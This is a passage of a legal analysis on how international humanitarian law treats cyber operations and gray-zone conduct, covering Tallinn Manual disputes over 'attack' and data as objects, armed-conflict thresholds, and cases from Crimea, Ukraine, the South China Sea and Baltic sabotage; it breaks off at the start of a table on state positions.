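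But the Manual's definition does not settle whether it counts as "damage" when a computer stops working but nothing is physically broken. Schmitt's *A Policy Approach for Addressing the “Cyber Attacks” and “Data as an Object” Debates* (Lieber Institute, 2024) calls the agreed text "deceptively ambiguous" for this reason. He was in the majority of experts who counted at least some loss of functionality as damage. The others did not think interference with functionality was enough.

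The majority then disagreed about how serious the loss must be. Some required physical repair or replacement parts. Others would include cases where the owner has to reinstall the operating system or restore special data the system needs to do its job (Schmitt 2019, *Wired Warfare 3.0*). A few thought it did not matter how the loss happened, so long as the system no longer worked as intended.

The narrow reading stays close to the ordinary meaning of "damage" and excludes familiar practices such as jamming enemy radio, which armies have not generally treated as an attack. The argument for including loss of functionality is that a disabled machine is as useless as a broken one to the people who depend on it. The compromise based on replacement parts is the hardest to defend. Under it, an operation that disables a hospital's computers is an attack if a technician has to replace a circuit board,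 but not if he can reinstall the software, even if reinstalling it takes longer and more patients suffer.

In 2015 the ICRC concluded that an operation designed to disable an object is an attack whether the attacker uses a bomb or code. It thought a very narrow definition of attack would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of protecting civilians. The Manual's experts agreed that causing mere inconvenience is not an attack but, as Schmitt reports, the ICRC pointed out that "inconvenience" has no definition.

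The experts also considered an operation that blocks e-mail throughout a country without damaging the computers that carry it. Most saw some logic in calling this an attack but thought the law did not yet do so. A minority expected states to treat it as an attack if it happened during a war. All agreed that other rules, including the ban on collective punishment, would still apply.

Some scholars argue that the targeting rules apply to more than attacks. Heather Harrison Dinniss, a specialist in cyber warfare, relies on Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, which requires the parties to a conflict to direct their "operations" only against military objectives. Nils Melzer, one of the Manual's experts, instead asks whether a cyber operation forms part of the hostilities. Under either approach, the rules would cover many operations that cause no physical damage. But armies may lawfully direct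 some operations at civilians, such as dropping leaflets or sending e-mails that urge surrender. Anyone who extends the rules to all operations still has to separate these from harmful ones.

### Four operations under each reading

Suppose that a state carries out four cyber operations during an IAC. None of the targets is a military objective.

- It shuts down a regional power grid. Railway signals fail and two trains collide, as the planners could have foreseen.
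- It corrupts the built-in software of a town hall's server so badly that the machine will not start. Engineers call such a machine "bricked". Nothing is burnt or broken, but the town has to replace a circuit board.
- It floods a bank's website for a day, so customers cannot make payments. The site works again when the flood stops.
- It changes figures in the tax office's records. The computers run normally, but thousands of people receive the wrong bill.

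The table shows whether each operation is an attack under the experts' different readings of "damage".

| | Physical harm only | Also repair or new parts | Also reinstalled software | Any serious loss of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power failure and train crash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bricked server | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One day of denied service | No | No | No | Yes, if it is more than an inconvenience |
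| Altered tax records | No | No | No | Unclear, because the computers still work |

The power failure is an attack on every reading only because the planners could expect the crash. If they had good reason to expect an hour-long blackout that hurt nobody, the experts would disagree about it as they do about the bank. If the town could revive the bricked server by reinstalling the software, the experts who say an attack must leave the system needing repair or new parts would no longer count it as one.

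The bank example shows how the restrictive reading could help a state avoid the law. Bombing the bank's computers to stop its payments for a day would be an unlawful attack on a civilian object. Under the restrictive reading, an army can stop the same payments with a flood of traffic, without having to show that the bank is a military objective or weigh the harm to customers. An army is gaming the classification if it adopts this reading so that it can disrupt civilian services that the targeting rules would otherwise protect. Choosing code over a bomb is not gaming in itself, because nobody dies and the building survives.

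### Whether data are objects

If the tax records are themselves objects, changing them might damage a civilian object even if it causes no damage to a computer. Rule 38 of the 2013 Manual, which became Rule 100 in 2017, repeats the Protocol's definition of a military objective and adds that computers and networks can qualify, but it does not mention data.

Most of the experts thought that data are not objects. They relied on the ICRC's 1987 Commentary on the Protocols, which describes an object as something "visible and tangible". They also cited the general rule that words in a treaty have their ordinary meaning, and thought that the ordinary meaning of "object" excludes intangible things. Data would still receive some protection on this view, because deleting a file may be an attack on the computer if it stops the computer from working.

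The minority objected that, on the majority's view, an army could delete very important civilian records without breaking the rules on attack. In 2013 they argued that data as such should count as an object for targeting purposes. By 2017 they argued that, at a minimum, the rules protect civilian data "essential" to the population's well-being. The Lieber Institute article lists social security data, tax records and bank accounts among the records that worried them. The majority answered that the minority was describing the law as it ought to be.

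The minority's 2017 position is easier for armed forces to accept because it excludes trivial data. But the treaty's ban on attacking civilian objects does not distinguish essential objects from trivial ones. If tax records are objects because they can be deleted, so is a private holiday photograph. The minority therefore has to rely on the purpose of the rules, rather than the meaning of "object", to explain where protection stops.

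### The exchange in the *Israel Law Review*

In 2015 the *Israel Law Review* published two articles criticising the majority, one by Kubo Mačák and one by Harrison Dinniss, and a reply by Schmitt.

Mačák (2015), in *Military Objectives 2.0*, found that the 1987 Commentary used the phrase "visible and tangible" to distinguish things from aims. In ordinary military language, an "objective" can be a bridge or victory. If an aim could be a lawful target, an army could bomb almost anything and claim that it was attacking the enemy's aim. The Commentary mentions computers only twice, once as a place to store treaties and once in a discussion of identity cards, so the phrase was hardly meant to settle whether an army may delete data.

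Mačák then argued that the meaning of "object" can change over time. The International Court of Justice held in 2009 that when states use a general term in a treaty of indefinite duration, lawyers should normally presume that they meant the term to evolve. He also compared the Protocol's official languages. The French and Spanish texts use *bien*, which means a good or property, and some French-speaking legal systems recognise intangible *biens*. His main argument was that an object in the Protocol is something an army can destroy, capture or neutralise, and data can be destroyed just as a bridge can.

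Mačák's point about the Commentary is convincing, but it removes only one of the majority's arguments. Schmitt's reply, *The Notion of 'Objects' during Cyber Operations* (2015), defended the view that nobody could definitively interpret existing law to include data. Schmitt cited Yoram Dinstein, an authority on the conduct of hostilities, who thinks the noun "objects" in itself refers to material and tangible things. The French and Spanish texts count against this reading but do not settle the matter, since *bien* can also mean an ordinary physical possession.

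Schmitt and Mačák also disagreed about how much evidence of state practice a new interpretation needs. Schmitt had written that claims going beyond physical harm described future law, because no state practice supported them. Mačák replied that the experts had not been so strict elsewhere. Most of them accepted, without citing any state practice, that people who organise entirely online can form an armed group. He noted that Schmitt had also cited none when he reinterpreted "acts of violence" as violent consequences. The criticism is fair, because if the experts could extend "violence" to cover opening a dam by computer, a lack of state practice alone cannot rule out extending "object" to data.

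In earlier work, Schmitt had raised two practical objections, one of which was that destroying data without physical effects resembles psychological warfare, which the targeting rules do not cover. Mačák answered that a drop in morale is hard to measure, whereas anyone with access can check whether a file still exists. He also cited Noam Lubell, who argues that psychological operations try to persuade people, while cyber operations inevitably cause some form of harm.

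The other objection was that states would never accept a rule that made it unlawful to delete one innocuous e-mail. Mačák compared the e-mail to a letter. The letter is a civilian object, and an army may not set out to burn it. But if the enemy has turned the post office into a military outpost, an army may attack the building and destroy the letters inside, as long as the loss is not excessive. He thought the same rules would work for e-mail, because no army would mount an operation just to delete one message.

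This deals with accidental losses better than deliberate ones. The Lieber Institute article describes operations that a warring state might want to carry out, such as inserting fake video into a national news broadcast or deleting tax records to make the war harder to finance. If all data are objects, many of these would be unlawful. Mačák allowed that misusing data might not count as harm, but he thought altering or deleting them probably would. A state that wants to keep such operations available therefore has a reason to reject his view. The trivial e-mail is a smaller problem than either side suggests. The experts already agreed that trivial physical damage does not make an operation an attack, and the same exception could apply to trivial damage to data.

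Mačák and Harrison Dinniss disagreed about which data count. According to Mačák, Harrison Dinniss limited her argument to code, the data that make a system operate. He also included content, such as health records and stock-exchange data. The difference matters to civilians because losing content can harm them even if every computer still works. France later protected content but not code, almost the reverse of her approach.

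### When data become a lawful target

Calling data an object also makes some data a lawful target, because an object that meets the test for a military objective loses its protection. Mačák gives weapons logs and timetables for military supplies as examples. He cites a British case about Gary McKinnon, whom American prosecutors accused of deleting logs from computers at a naval weapons station. The logs recorded the location, condition and battle readiness of ships, and in a war an enemy could lawfully delete such data.

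Mačák considered whether data could be a military objective without being an object. The Protocol's wording seems to allow this, since its definition of military objectives applies only "in so far as objects are concerned". He rejected the idea because it would leave lawyers with no test for which data an army may target. The test for objects would not apply, and the rules for targeting people would make no sense for data, which cannot be a combatant.

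Civilian data can lose their protection if an army starts to use them, for instance by planning troop movements with a railway's timetable. A state might go further and argue that tax records are a military objective because taxes pay for the war. A United States naval handbook accepts attacks on economic objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, though most of the Tallinn Manual's experts rejected that approach.

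But if data are not objects, the rule against attacking civilian objects does not protect the timetable or the tax records. A state may delete them without showing any military advantage, unless the deletion damages something else or another rule forbids it. Treating data as objects requires an army to explain why the data are a lawful target and to consider how their loss would affect civilians, so it gives the army no new freedom in these cases.

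The experts did protect some data. Rule 71 of Schmitt's 2013 Manual covers medical data, and the commentary forbids interfering with records that patients need for their care, whether or not the interference is an attack. Mačák welcomed the result but called the reasoning contradictory, because the rule forbids making medical data "the object of attack" although the majority thought that data are not objects. The better explanation is that IHL already gives medical services special protection, which does not depend on the definition of an attack. That protection does not extend to other civilian data, such as pension records.

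### Whether a cyber operation can start an armed conflict

These questions arise only if there is an armed conflict. Under Rule 22 of the 2013 Manual, now Rule 82, an international armed conflict exists whenever there are hostilities between two or more states, even if they consist only of cyber operations. The experts agreed unanimously that cyber operations alone could be enough. They gave the example of a cyber operation that starts a fire at a small military installation. Lawyers who accept a very low threshold for conflicts between states would count this as an armed conflict, but those who require more intense fighting would not.

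A government cannot avoid an international armed conflict by having a civilian intelligence agency carry out the operation instead of soldiers. It may also become a party to one through the actions of hackers. For organised groups, the experts applied the overall-control test from *Tadić*. For individual hackers or a loose crowd, like those who targeted Estonia, the state must have given specific instructions or approved their conduct afterwards.

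The experts could not agree whether the damage Stuxnet did to Iran's centrifuges was enough to make the operation an armed conflict. They also did not know whether a state was responsible. If one was, and if the low threshold is correct, that state and Iran were in an international armed conflict from the moment the worm first caused physical damage. Iran would then have had to treat any captured member of the other state's armed forces as a prisoner of war. International humanitarian law would also have allowed Iran to attack the other state's military bases, though the UN Charter would have separately limited its use of force.

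Neither side had much interest in calling Stuxnet an armed conflict. Whoever released the worm wanted to keep it secret, and Iran played down the damage. Mačák notes that it was already targeting Iranian organisations in June 2009, thirteen months before its discovery. If the threshold for armed conflict is low, one might have begun without the victim's knowledge. This is legally possible, but a government cannot apply the Geneva Conventions to a conflict it does not know about. Iran's silence, like the silence of states after border clashes, is poor evidence of where the threshold lies.

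The disagreement over the meaning of "attack" also affects when a conflict begins. The experts agreed that hostilities exist whenever one state carries out a cyber attack on another. A state that counts only physical harm as an attack can therefore argue that disabling another country's computers does not start a conflict and so does not trigger IHL. If a conflict already exists, the state can use the same definition to argue that IHL's targeting rules do not apply to the operation.

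Under a broader definition that counted every serious loss of functionality as an attack, two states could be in an IAC after one disabled a few of the other's office computers. The laws of war would then permit each to kill the other's soldiers without warning. A lawyer could reasonably support a broad definition for operations during a war and still want a higher threshold for deciding that a war has started. That would protect civilians during the fighting without giving governments an easy way to claim wartime powers, but it would break the link that the experts made between attacks and hostilities.

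### Hackers as a party to a civil war

Rule 23 of Schmitt's 2013 Manual, now Rule 83, uses the *Tadić* tests of intensity and organisation to determine whether a non-international armed conflict (NIAC) exists. According to the Manual, cyber operations alone would be intense enough only in rare cases. Deleting data, even on a large scale, would not be enough, nor would defacing government websites or blocking parts of the internet. The experts could not agree whether severe cyber operations that destroy nothing could turn violent riots into an armed conflict.

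The organisation test raised a new problem because hackers may never meet. Most experts thought a group could still be organised if it had leaders who assigned targets, shared tools and checked the results. A website that offers malware and a list of targets to anyone does not create an armed group. A crowd that uses the same site at the same time without coordinating is a harder case. Most experts thought this was not an organised group either, but others would consider whether someone was informally directing it.

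The experts disagreed again about whether an online group must be able to make its members obey IHL. The ICRC's Cordula Droege, who attended as an observer, thought such a group could not have the necessary discipline. A leader who knows members only by their usernames can exclude them from a chat room but cannot arrest or try them. But some leaders could withhold the tools or passwords that members need, which may be more effective than a weak rebel commander's authority.

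The strict tests of intensity and organisation for a non-international armed conflict protect people in online groups from being treated too readily as parties to one. If a government could call a group of teenage hackers an armed group, it might claim the right to kill them. When the tests are not met, police can still arrest hackers under ordinary criminal law.

### What the ICRC and states have said since

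In its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention, the ICRC wrote that cyber operations between states can start an international armed conflict if they have effects similar to those of conventional force, such as killing people or destroying property. It left open whether purely disruptive operations could also start one. France accepted in 2019 that a conflict consisting only of cyber operations was possible in principle. Germany wrote in 2021 that hostilities between states may take place entirely by cyber means.

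Governments have been much slower to apply this idea to a real event. Schmitt's 2013 Tallinn Manual reported that nobody had publicly described an international armed conflict as starting solely in cyberspace, and that still appears true in 2026. After a cyber operation disrupted its government services in July 2022, Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations, but it did not claim that an armed conflict had begun.

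For a time, some governments would not confirm that IHL applied to cyber operations. In 2015, a UN group of government-appointed experts had accepted that humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction were established legal principles. Schmitt writes that two years later Russia, China and several other countries refused to say expressly that IHL applied. Cuba argued that saying so would legitimise military action in cyberspace. But IHL has never depended on approval of a war, and refusing to apply it would leave civilians less protected if one broke out. In 2021, a later UN group, which included Russia and China, accepted that IHL applies in armed conflict but called for further study of how and when its principles apply to cyber operations.

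In 2021 the Tallinn centre launched a planned five-year revision, *Tallinn Manual 3.0*, that would take account of the positions states had published since 2017. When Schmitt reviewed the disputes over attack and data for the Lieber Institute in September 2024, he was still citing the 2017 edition. He saw little hope that states would settle either dispute in the foreseeable future and proposed policies they could adopt in the meantime.

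## Gray-zone force since 2014

Since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, military writers have used the term "gray zone" for hostile conduct that a state keeps below the level its opponent would treat as war. Examples include cyber operations, unmarked troops, militia-crewed fishing boats, sabotage and disinformation. "Hybrid warfare" refers to a similar mixture of military and civilian methods. Neither term is a legal category, so a lawyer still has to ask whether an act is a use of force, an armed attack or part of an armed conflict.

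### Three thresholds that do not line up

The right of self-defence under the UN Charter depends on an armed attack. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" count as armed attacks. Sending armed bands across a border counts if its "scale and effects" would have made it an armed attack had regular soldiers done it. A "mere frontier incident" does not count, and neither does supplying rebels with weapons.

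International humanitarian law (IHL) has a separate trigger. Consider again the patrol that crosses a disputed border, exchanges fire for ten minutes and leaves one soldier in the other side's hands. The patrol has probably used force unlawfully, but on the Court's test this is a frontier incident, so the other state may not bomb the patrol's base in self-defence. On the ICRC's view the two states are nevertheless in an international armed conflict (IAC), and the captured soldier is a prisoner of war. Small changes to the facts change the answers:

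| Incident | Unlawful use of force? | Armed attack? | Armed conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patrol exchanges fire and loses a soldier. | Probably | No, on the Court's test | Yes for the ICRC; no for the International Law Association |
| The patrol misreads its map and goes home without firing. | Probably not | No | No |
| A state arms rebels across the border but does not help plan their campaign. | It can be | No | Not between the two states, though the rebels may be in a NIAC with their government |
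| An army occupies a province and nobody resists. | Yes | Yes, on most views | Yes, because occupation is enough |

Nasu explains in *Legal Aspects of Grey Zone and Hybrid Threats* that courts and states developed the two thresholds separately, each for a sensible reason. The threshold for self-defence is high so that small clashes do not turn into wars, while the threshold for armed conflict between states is low so that IHL protects more people. As a result, a government can be in an armed conflict without the right to fight back beyond the immediate clash.

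The United States avoids this by treating any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. Nasu thinks the US position fits better with the low threshold for an international armed conflict. It also gives two governments that claim the same strip of border more occasions to open fire on each other, with each considering its own actions lawful.

The limits on how a victim state may respond are less clear than many accounts suggest. According to Nasu, a state that suffers a lesser use of force may protest or suspend some of its own obligations, but may not respond with force. The 1986 judgment, however, expressly barred only third states from responding with force on the victim's behalf. The UN's International Law Commission later took the position that countermeasures may never involve force, and most lawyers agree.

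In the same case, the United States said that its operations against Nicaragua, which began in 1981, were in defence of El Salvador. The Court found that El Salvador did not publicly declare itself the victim of an armed attack until August 1984, and that the United States had never reported its use of self-defence to the Security Council. The judges treated both facts as evidence against the American claim.

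An aggressor can exploit the high threshold for self-defence by keeping each act small. Sari (2015), in *Legal Aspects of Hybrid Warfare*, points out that NATO's promise of collective defence uses the same term as the law of self-defence, "armed attack", so an operation below that threshold does not trigger it. Most gray-zone conduct therefore seems designed to avoid retaliation rather than IHL. But the denials that help a state avoid retaliation can also deprive captured soldiers and civilians of protection, as they did in Ukraine.

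### Crimea and eastern Ukraine

On 27 February 2014 armed men in uniforms without insignia seized the parliament and other government buildings in Simferopol, the capital of Crimea. President Putin said in early March that they were local self-defence units. The denial was easier to maintain because Russia already had troops in Crimea, under an agreement that let its Black Sea Fleet use the port of Sevastopol. Russia backed a referendum and announced on 18 March that Crimea was part of Russia. In mid-April Putin acknowledged that Russian soldiers had stood behind the local units.

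Russia took Crimea with very little shooting, but Common Article 2 of the Geneva Conventions also covers occupation that meets no resistance. In November 2016, Fatou Bensouda, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, concluded that an international armed conflict had begun by 26 February 2014, because Russia had deployed soldiers to take control of territory without Ukraine's consent. She did not need to decide whether the intervention was lawful. The law governing such conflicts continued to apply after the annexation for as long as the occupation lasted.

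bpb's *Dokumentation Untersuchungen des Internationalen Strafgerichtshofs zur Annexion der Krim*, a reprint of parts of her report by a German public education agency, includes two practical consequences. Russia imposed its citizenship on Crimean men and made them liable for military service. It also reportedly moved some 179 people from prisons in Crimea to prisons in Russia. If Crimea is Russian, these are ordinary acts of government. If it is occupied, the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupier to conscript the inhabitants or forcibly transfer them out of the territory.

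The fighting in eastern Ukraine was harder to classify, because local armed groups did much of it. The prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court (2017) summarised its findings in three parts:

- By 30 April 2014 the fighting was intense enough, and the groups organised enough, for a non-international armed conflict (NIAC) with Ukraine.
- From 14 July 2014 at the latest there was also an IAC, because Russian and Ukrainian forces were fighting each other directly. The evidence included shelling of each other's positions and the capture of each other's soldiers.
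- If Russia had overall control of the armed groups, the whole war was international. The office was still examining this.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a different question for both territories, whether Russia owed human rights duties there. In a decision published in January 2021, it held that Russia had effective control of Crimea from 27 February 2014. It relied on the near doubling of Russian troops there between late January and mid-March, the troops' actions, and Putin's later statements. In January 2023, it held that Russia had control of the separatist areas in the east from 11 May 2014, citing the presence of Russian soldiers, weapons supplies, artillery support from across the border, and political and economic backing.

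The Court used IHL as well as the human rights convention, although the convention's test of effective control differs from the IHL tests for armed conflict and occupation. In June 2024 it held that Russia could not rely on Russian law to justify its measures in Crimea, because extending that law to the peninsula had breached IHL. In July 2025 it found Russia responsible for widespread abuses in eastern Ukraine and for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which killed 298 people.

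A Dutch criminal court tried four men in their absence over the downing of Flight MH17. In November 2022 it found that Russia, despite its denials, had overall control of the Donetsk separatists from mid-May 2014, which made the conflict international. But the court refused the defendants a soldier's immunity from prosecution, partly because Russia had always denied that they were fighting on its behalf.

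Regular soldiers suffered from the same denial. In May 2015 Ukraine captured two wounded Russians, Alexander Alexandrov and Yevgeny Yerofeyev, who told international monitors that they were serving soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Russia's defence ministry said they had already left the army. Ukraine, which called its campaign an "anti-terror operation", tried them for terrorism and for waging an aggressive war, and a Kyiv court sentenced each to fourteen years in prison. In an international armed conflict they should have been prisoners of war, and Ukraine could not have punished them merely for fighting. Ukraine released them in a prisoner exchange in 2016.

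Ukraine also avoided the word "war", because declaring martial law would have prevented the presidential election due in May 2014 and the "anti-terror" label denied the separatists any status. Russia probably denied its involvement to reduce the risk of sanctions and of Western military help for Kyiv. No published internal record shows that Russian officials did so to avoid the Geneva Conventions. But Russia used state military power while disowning the soldiers and fighters it acted through, which fits the main sign of classification gaming.

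The later rulings established that the labels had been wrong, but too late for many of the people affected. The prosecutor's findings were still preliminary when she reported that at least 2,505 civilians had allegedly been killed in the hostilities in eastern Ukraine between April 2014 and August 2017.

### The "special military operation"

On 24 February 2022 Russia openly invaded Ukraine and called the invasion a "special military operation". The name had no effect under international humanitarian law, because Russia and Ukraine were in an international armed conflict on any view of how much force that requires. Russia even reported to the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence, a claim few governments accepted.

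The label "special military operation" mattered inside Russia. In March 2022 the authorities made it a crime to spread "false information" about the armed forces, and they punished people for calling the invasion a war. The label also suggested a short campaign by professional soldiers, until Putin announced a partial mobilisation that September.

Calling the fighting an "incident" in 1937 had given Japanese officials an argument for withholding prisoner-of-war status. By 2022 a government that wanted the same result needed a different legal category. In June 2022 a court run by Russian-backed separatists sentenced two Britons and a Moroccan to death as mercenaries, although they had been serving in Ukraine's armed forces. IHL denies prisoner-of-war status to mercenaries, but members of the armed forces of a party to the conflict are not mercenaries. Russia later released the three men in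 an exchange. In September 2022 Russia also announced the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions. Under Article 47 of the Fourth Convention, annexation does not deprive the inhabitants of the Convention's protection.

### Coastguards, militias and blockades

At sea, governments can present the use of force as policing, because coastguards routinely stop and board ships. The Lieber Institute's *Hybrid Threats and Grey Zone Conflict Symposium* gives the example of the Kerch Strait, between Crimea and Russia. In November 2018 the Russian coastguard fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels there and captured 24 sailors. Russia charged them with crossing its border illegally. Russia and Ukraine were already in an international armed conflict, so the sailors should have had prisoner-of-war status.

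Ukraine took the case to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, where both governments changed how they described the incident. Russia argued that it was a "military activity", which would have put it outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. Ukraine called it law enforcement, although it had described the sailors as prisoners of war. In May 2019 the tribunal provisionally accepted Ukraine's argument and ordered the sailors' release, and Russia sent them home in a prisoner exchange that September. Neither government necessarily contradicted itself, because "military activity" in the law of the sea is not the same as "armed conflict". But Russia gained from treating the sailors as ordinary offenders at home while telling the tribunal that their capture was military.

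China presses its claims in the South China Sea with coastguard ships and a maritime militia that often operates from fishing boats. A 2021 law authorises the coastguard to act against foreign ships in vaguely defined "waters under China's jurisdiction". At Second Thomas Shoal, where the Philippines keeps a grounded navy ship as an outpost, Chinese crews have used lasers and water cannon against supply boats and rammed them. The Lieber Institute interprets these methods as an attempt to stay below the threshold of armed conflict.

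The victim may also prefer the lower category. In June 2024 Chinese coastguards with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats near the shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. A senior Philippine official called it probably a misunderstanding or an accident, and the government declined to call it an armed attack, a term that could have triggered its defence treaty with the United States. President Marcos later said the incident was deliberate and illegal but still not an armed attack. His position is defensible under *Nicaragua* and gave both sides a way to avoid a war.

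Militia boats would create a more serious problem if a war started. The law of naval warfare protects small coastal fishing boats from capture as long as they take no part in the fighting. A boat that reports an enemy fleet's position can lose that protection, and its crew may be taking a direct part in hostilities. An opposing commander who cannot tell whether a crew are militia or ordinary fishermen must presume that they are civilians. Under fire, some commanders will get this wrong and attack fishermen who have no connection to the militia.

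The American "quarantine" of Cuba is an older example of avoiding a legal label at sea. In October 1962 President Kennedy sent the navy to stop Soviet missiles from reaching the island, and his advisers avoided the word "blockade" because it traditionally meant an act of war. The quarantine was also narrower than a blockade, which closes a coast to all ships. The navy turned back only ships carrying offensive weapons and let food and fuel through. Kennedy's lawyers relied on a resolution of the Organization of American States instead of claiming self-defence. Stopping foreign ships on the high seas still threatened force, and the legal argument for it remains contested.

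During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's interpretation, this was arguably enough to create an international armed conflict, but neither government treated it as one. The United States called its naval blockade of Cuba a "quarantine", and in December 2025 American officials used the word again for stopping oil tankers off Venezuela.

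China could use a similar label against Taiwan, which it regards as its own territory. In 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described scenarios in which Beijing requires ships bound for Taiwan to follow Chinese customs rules and sends its coastguard to enforce them. The UN's 1974 definition of aggression lists a blockade of a state's ports by another state's armed forces, but not customs inspection.

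Under the law of blockade, a navy may attack a merchant ship that refuses to stop after a warning. It may not impose a blockade to starve civilians, and it must let relief supplies through if civilians run short of food. A government that calls its operation customs enforcement avoids these duties but also gives up the wartime permission to attack merchant ships. If its coastguard turned back most of the fuel for an island that imports nearly all its energy, the effect on the population could be the same as that of a blockade. Calling the operation a blockade would be an exaggeration if the coastguard only checked papers and delayed a few ships.

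Any fighting over Taiwan would also reopen the dispute about which conflicts are international and which are internal. China would probably call it an internal matter. Many states do not recognise Taiwan as a state but would be reluctant to let Beijing treat captured Taiwanese soldiers as criminals.

### Sabotage, drones and cables in Europe

European governments have faced a run of incidents that they link to Russia and have mostly treated as crimes:

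- **Cables.** On 25 December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and damaged a power cable and several data cables. Finland prosecuted the captain and two officers. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because the damage had occurred outside Finnish territorial waters, where it thought that only the ship's flag state or the officers' own countries could prosecute. Finland seized another ship, the *Fitburg*, over a damaged cable on 31 December 2025. The police opened a criminal investigation and released the ship in January 2026.
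- **Drones.** In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Poland's military command called it an act of aggression. The government asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty and did not invoke collective defence under Article 5.
- **Railways.** In November 2025 an explosion damaged the line from Warsaw to Lublin. The foreign minister spoke of state terrorism, while prosecutors charged two Ukrainian citizens with sabotage on behalf of Russian intelligence.

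None of the governments in these cases claimed to be in an armed conflict with Russia. They were not gaming legal classification, because their restraint leaves European police and soldiers under the stricter law-enforcement rules. The governments were also unsure of the facts. Russia denied aiming at Poland, and even in the ICRC's view, a drone that strays across a border by mistake does not start a conflict.

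The railway case is legally harder. If a court established that Russian officers had ordered the bombing, lawyers who accept a very low threshold for armed conflict would have to consider whether Russia and Poland were in an IAC. Because the line carried supplies to Ukraine, one could also argue that the explosion was part of the existing war and therefore governed by IHL. Poland has little to gain from either argument while its police can look for the suspects under ordinary criminal law.

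### Whether the gray zone is a gap in the law

Sari agrees that aggressors did not create the thresholds in international law, but he thinks their systematic exploitation of them is new. He also doubts that lawyers can solve the problem by defining the thresholds more exactly, because states left many of them vague on purpose or could not agree on them. A later study, *Hybrid threats and the law* (Sari, 2021), describes denial, the use of proxies and the exploitation of legal gaps as tactics in a wider competition. It recommends that European governments keep a register of their legal weak points, correct those they can, and prepare for the rest.

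In *‘Hybrid threats’, ‘grey zones’, ‘competition’, and ‘proxies’* (January 2025), ICRC lawyers D'Cunha, Ferraro and Rodenhäuser object to the idea that gray-zone conduct happens between war and peace. They argue that "hybrid" acts need no new test, because IHL governs them if they start an armed conflict or form part of one, and peacetime law governs them otherwise. Economic measures, election meddling, influence operations and espionage do not start a conflict by themselves. If governments cannot tell who cut a cable, that is "a factual difficulty, not a legal one".

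This is right about Crimea, where the old rule on occupation clearly applied once investigators knew that the unmarked men were Russian soldiers. But some of the difficulty is legal, because lawyers still disagree about whether a conflict between states needs a minimum level of violence and about when cyber operations can start one. The ICRC lawyers present their own view on the first question as settled law, and their list of activities that do not start a conflict leaves out physical sabotage, which troubles European governments most.

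Sari and the ICRC lawyers disagree less than their language suggests, because he is mainly concerned with when a state or an alliance may respond with force, and they with when IHL protects people. Nasu connects the two concerns. He denies that there is a legal vacuum and blames the structure of international law, which depends on each state's good faith. A government that follows the rules limits its own response to an opponent that uses proxies and modern technology to hide its part in the operation.

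In *Legal Deterrence by Denial*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, the political scientist Maass (2025) proposes a new international crime of gray-zone aggression. He starts from the current definition of aggression, which requires "armed force" and so excludes every unarmed act. The new crime would cover a state's use of "unarmed means" against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence. States would also criminalise particular methods, such as sabotage and election interference, and share intelligence and police work to make these methods more expensive and less likely to succeed.

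Maass rejects the alternative of allowing armed self-defence against such acts. He argues that states usually choose gray-zone methods where the victim does not want a war, so legal permission to start one would deter little and give aggressors a new pretext. He also rejects a code of conduct for gray-zone operations modelled on the laws of war, because it would imply that some of these operations are acceptable.

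The *Eagle S* ruling supports part of this plan, since Finland had the suspects and the ship but the judges found that it lacked jurisdiction. The proposed definition is less convincing. Maass lists sabotage among his examples, but a bomb on a railway line is not an "unarmed means". He also counts the annexation of Crimea as a gray-zone operation, but Russia took it with soldiers, and existing law already treats invasion and annexation by force as aggression. The new category would give Russia's actions a milder label than the facts support. Maass admits that rules against disinformation could threaten free speech, and that Russia, China and Iran may refuse to join. The United States, which has its own long record of covert operations, might also refuse.

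### What a lower threshold would cost civilians

Lowering the threshold for armed conflict would make IHL cover more of the sabotage that governments keep getting away with. Its protections would apply earlier, but so would the authority to attack military objectives, which, as the Lieber Institute notes, IHL also provides.

Suppose a foreign intelligence officer pays a nineteen-year-old over a messaging app to set fire to a warehouse that holds military supplies. In peacetime the police must try to arrest him, and a guard may shoot him only if it is strictly necessary to protect life. In an armed conflict he may be taking a direct part in hostilities while he carries out the attack, and many lawyers think soldiers could then shoot him without trying to arrest him first. If they also killed a passer-by, that could be lawful too. The warehouse would also become a lawful target for the officer's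 state, whose missiles might kill the people working in it.

A lower threshold for a non-international armed conflict would be worse for the young man in one respect, because his own state could treat a loose network of paid saboteurs as an armed group and claim wartime powers against its members. Those members would have no immunity from prosecution if captured.

The low threshold for an international armed conflict is easier to defend because it gives captured soldiers prisoner-of-war status from the first clash. The UN Charter still limits what the two governments may do next, so a state does not gain a right to retaliate by accepting the ICRC's view. But once international humanitarian law applies, soldiers may consider only what that law permits, particularly if their government already believes that any use of force against it is an armed attack. D'Cunha and colleagues warn that calling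 an incident "war" when it is not one risks "adding fuel to the fire". Civilians near a damaged cable or a burnt warehouse are usually safer if the government responds with a police investigation, even when it suspects that another state ordered the sabotage.

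## States take sides on cyber attacks and data, 2019 to 2026

The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether disabling a computer is an attack and whether data are objects, and only governments can settle either question. Since 2019 a growing number of governments have published national positions, which explain how they think international law applies to cyber operations. A government's position covers all future operations, including its enemies', so it helps show whether a legal claim the government makes later is sincere.

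### How governments divide

In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Biggio and Kastelic (2026) found that 36 states had published these positions by the end of 2025, and that 32 of those states discussed international humanitarian law (IHL) in theirs. They sorted the states' views on attacks and data into two readings. Under the restrictive reading, an attack requires physical harm, and data is not an object. The expansive reading also accepts loss of functionality as harm and protects at least essential civilian data.

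| | Restrictive | Expansive | Undecided, or silent on the meaning | Total |
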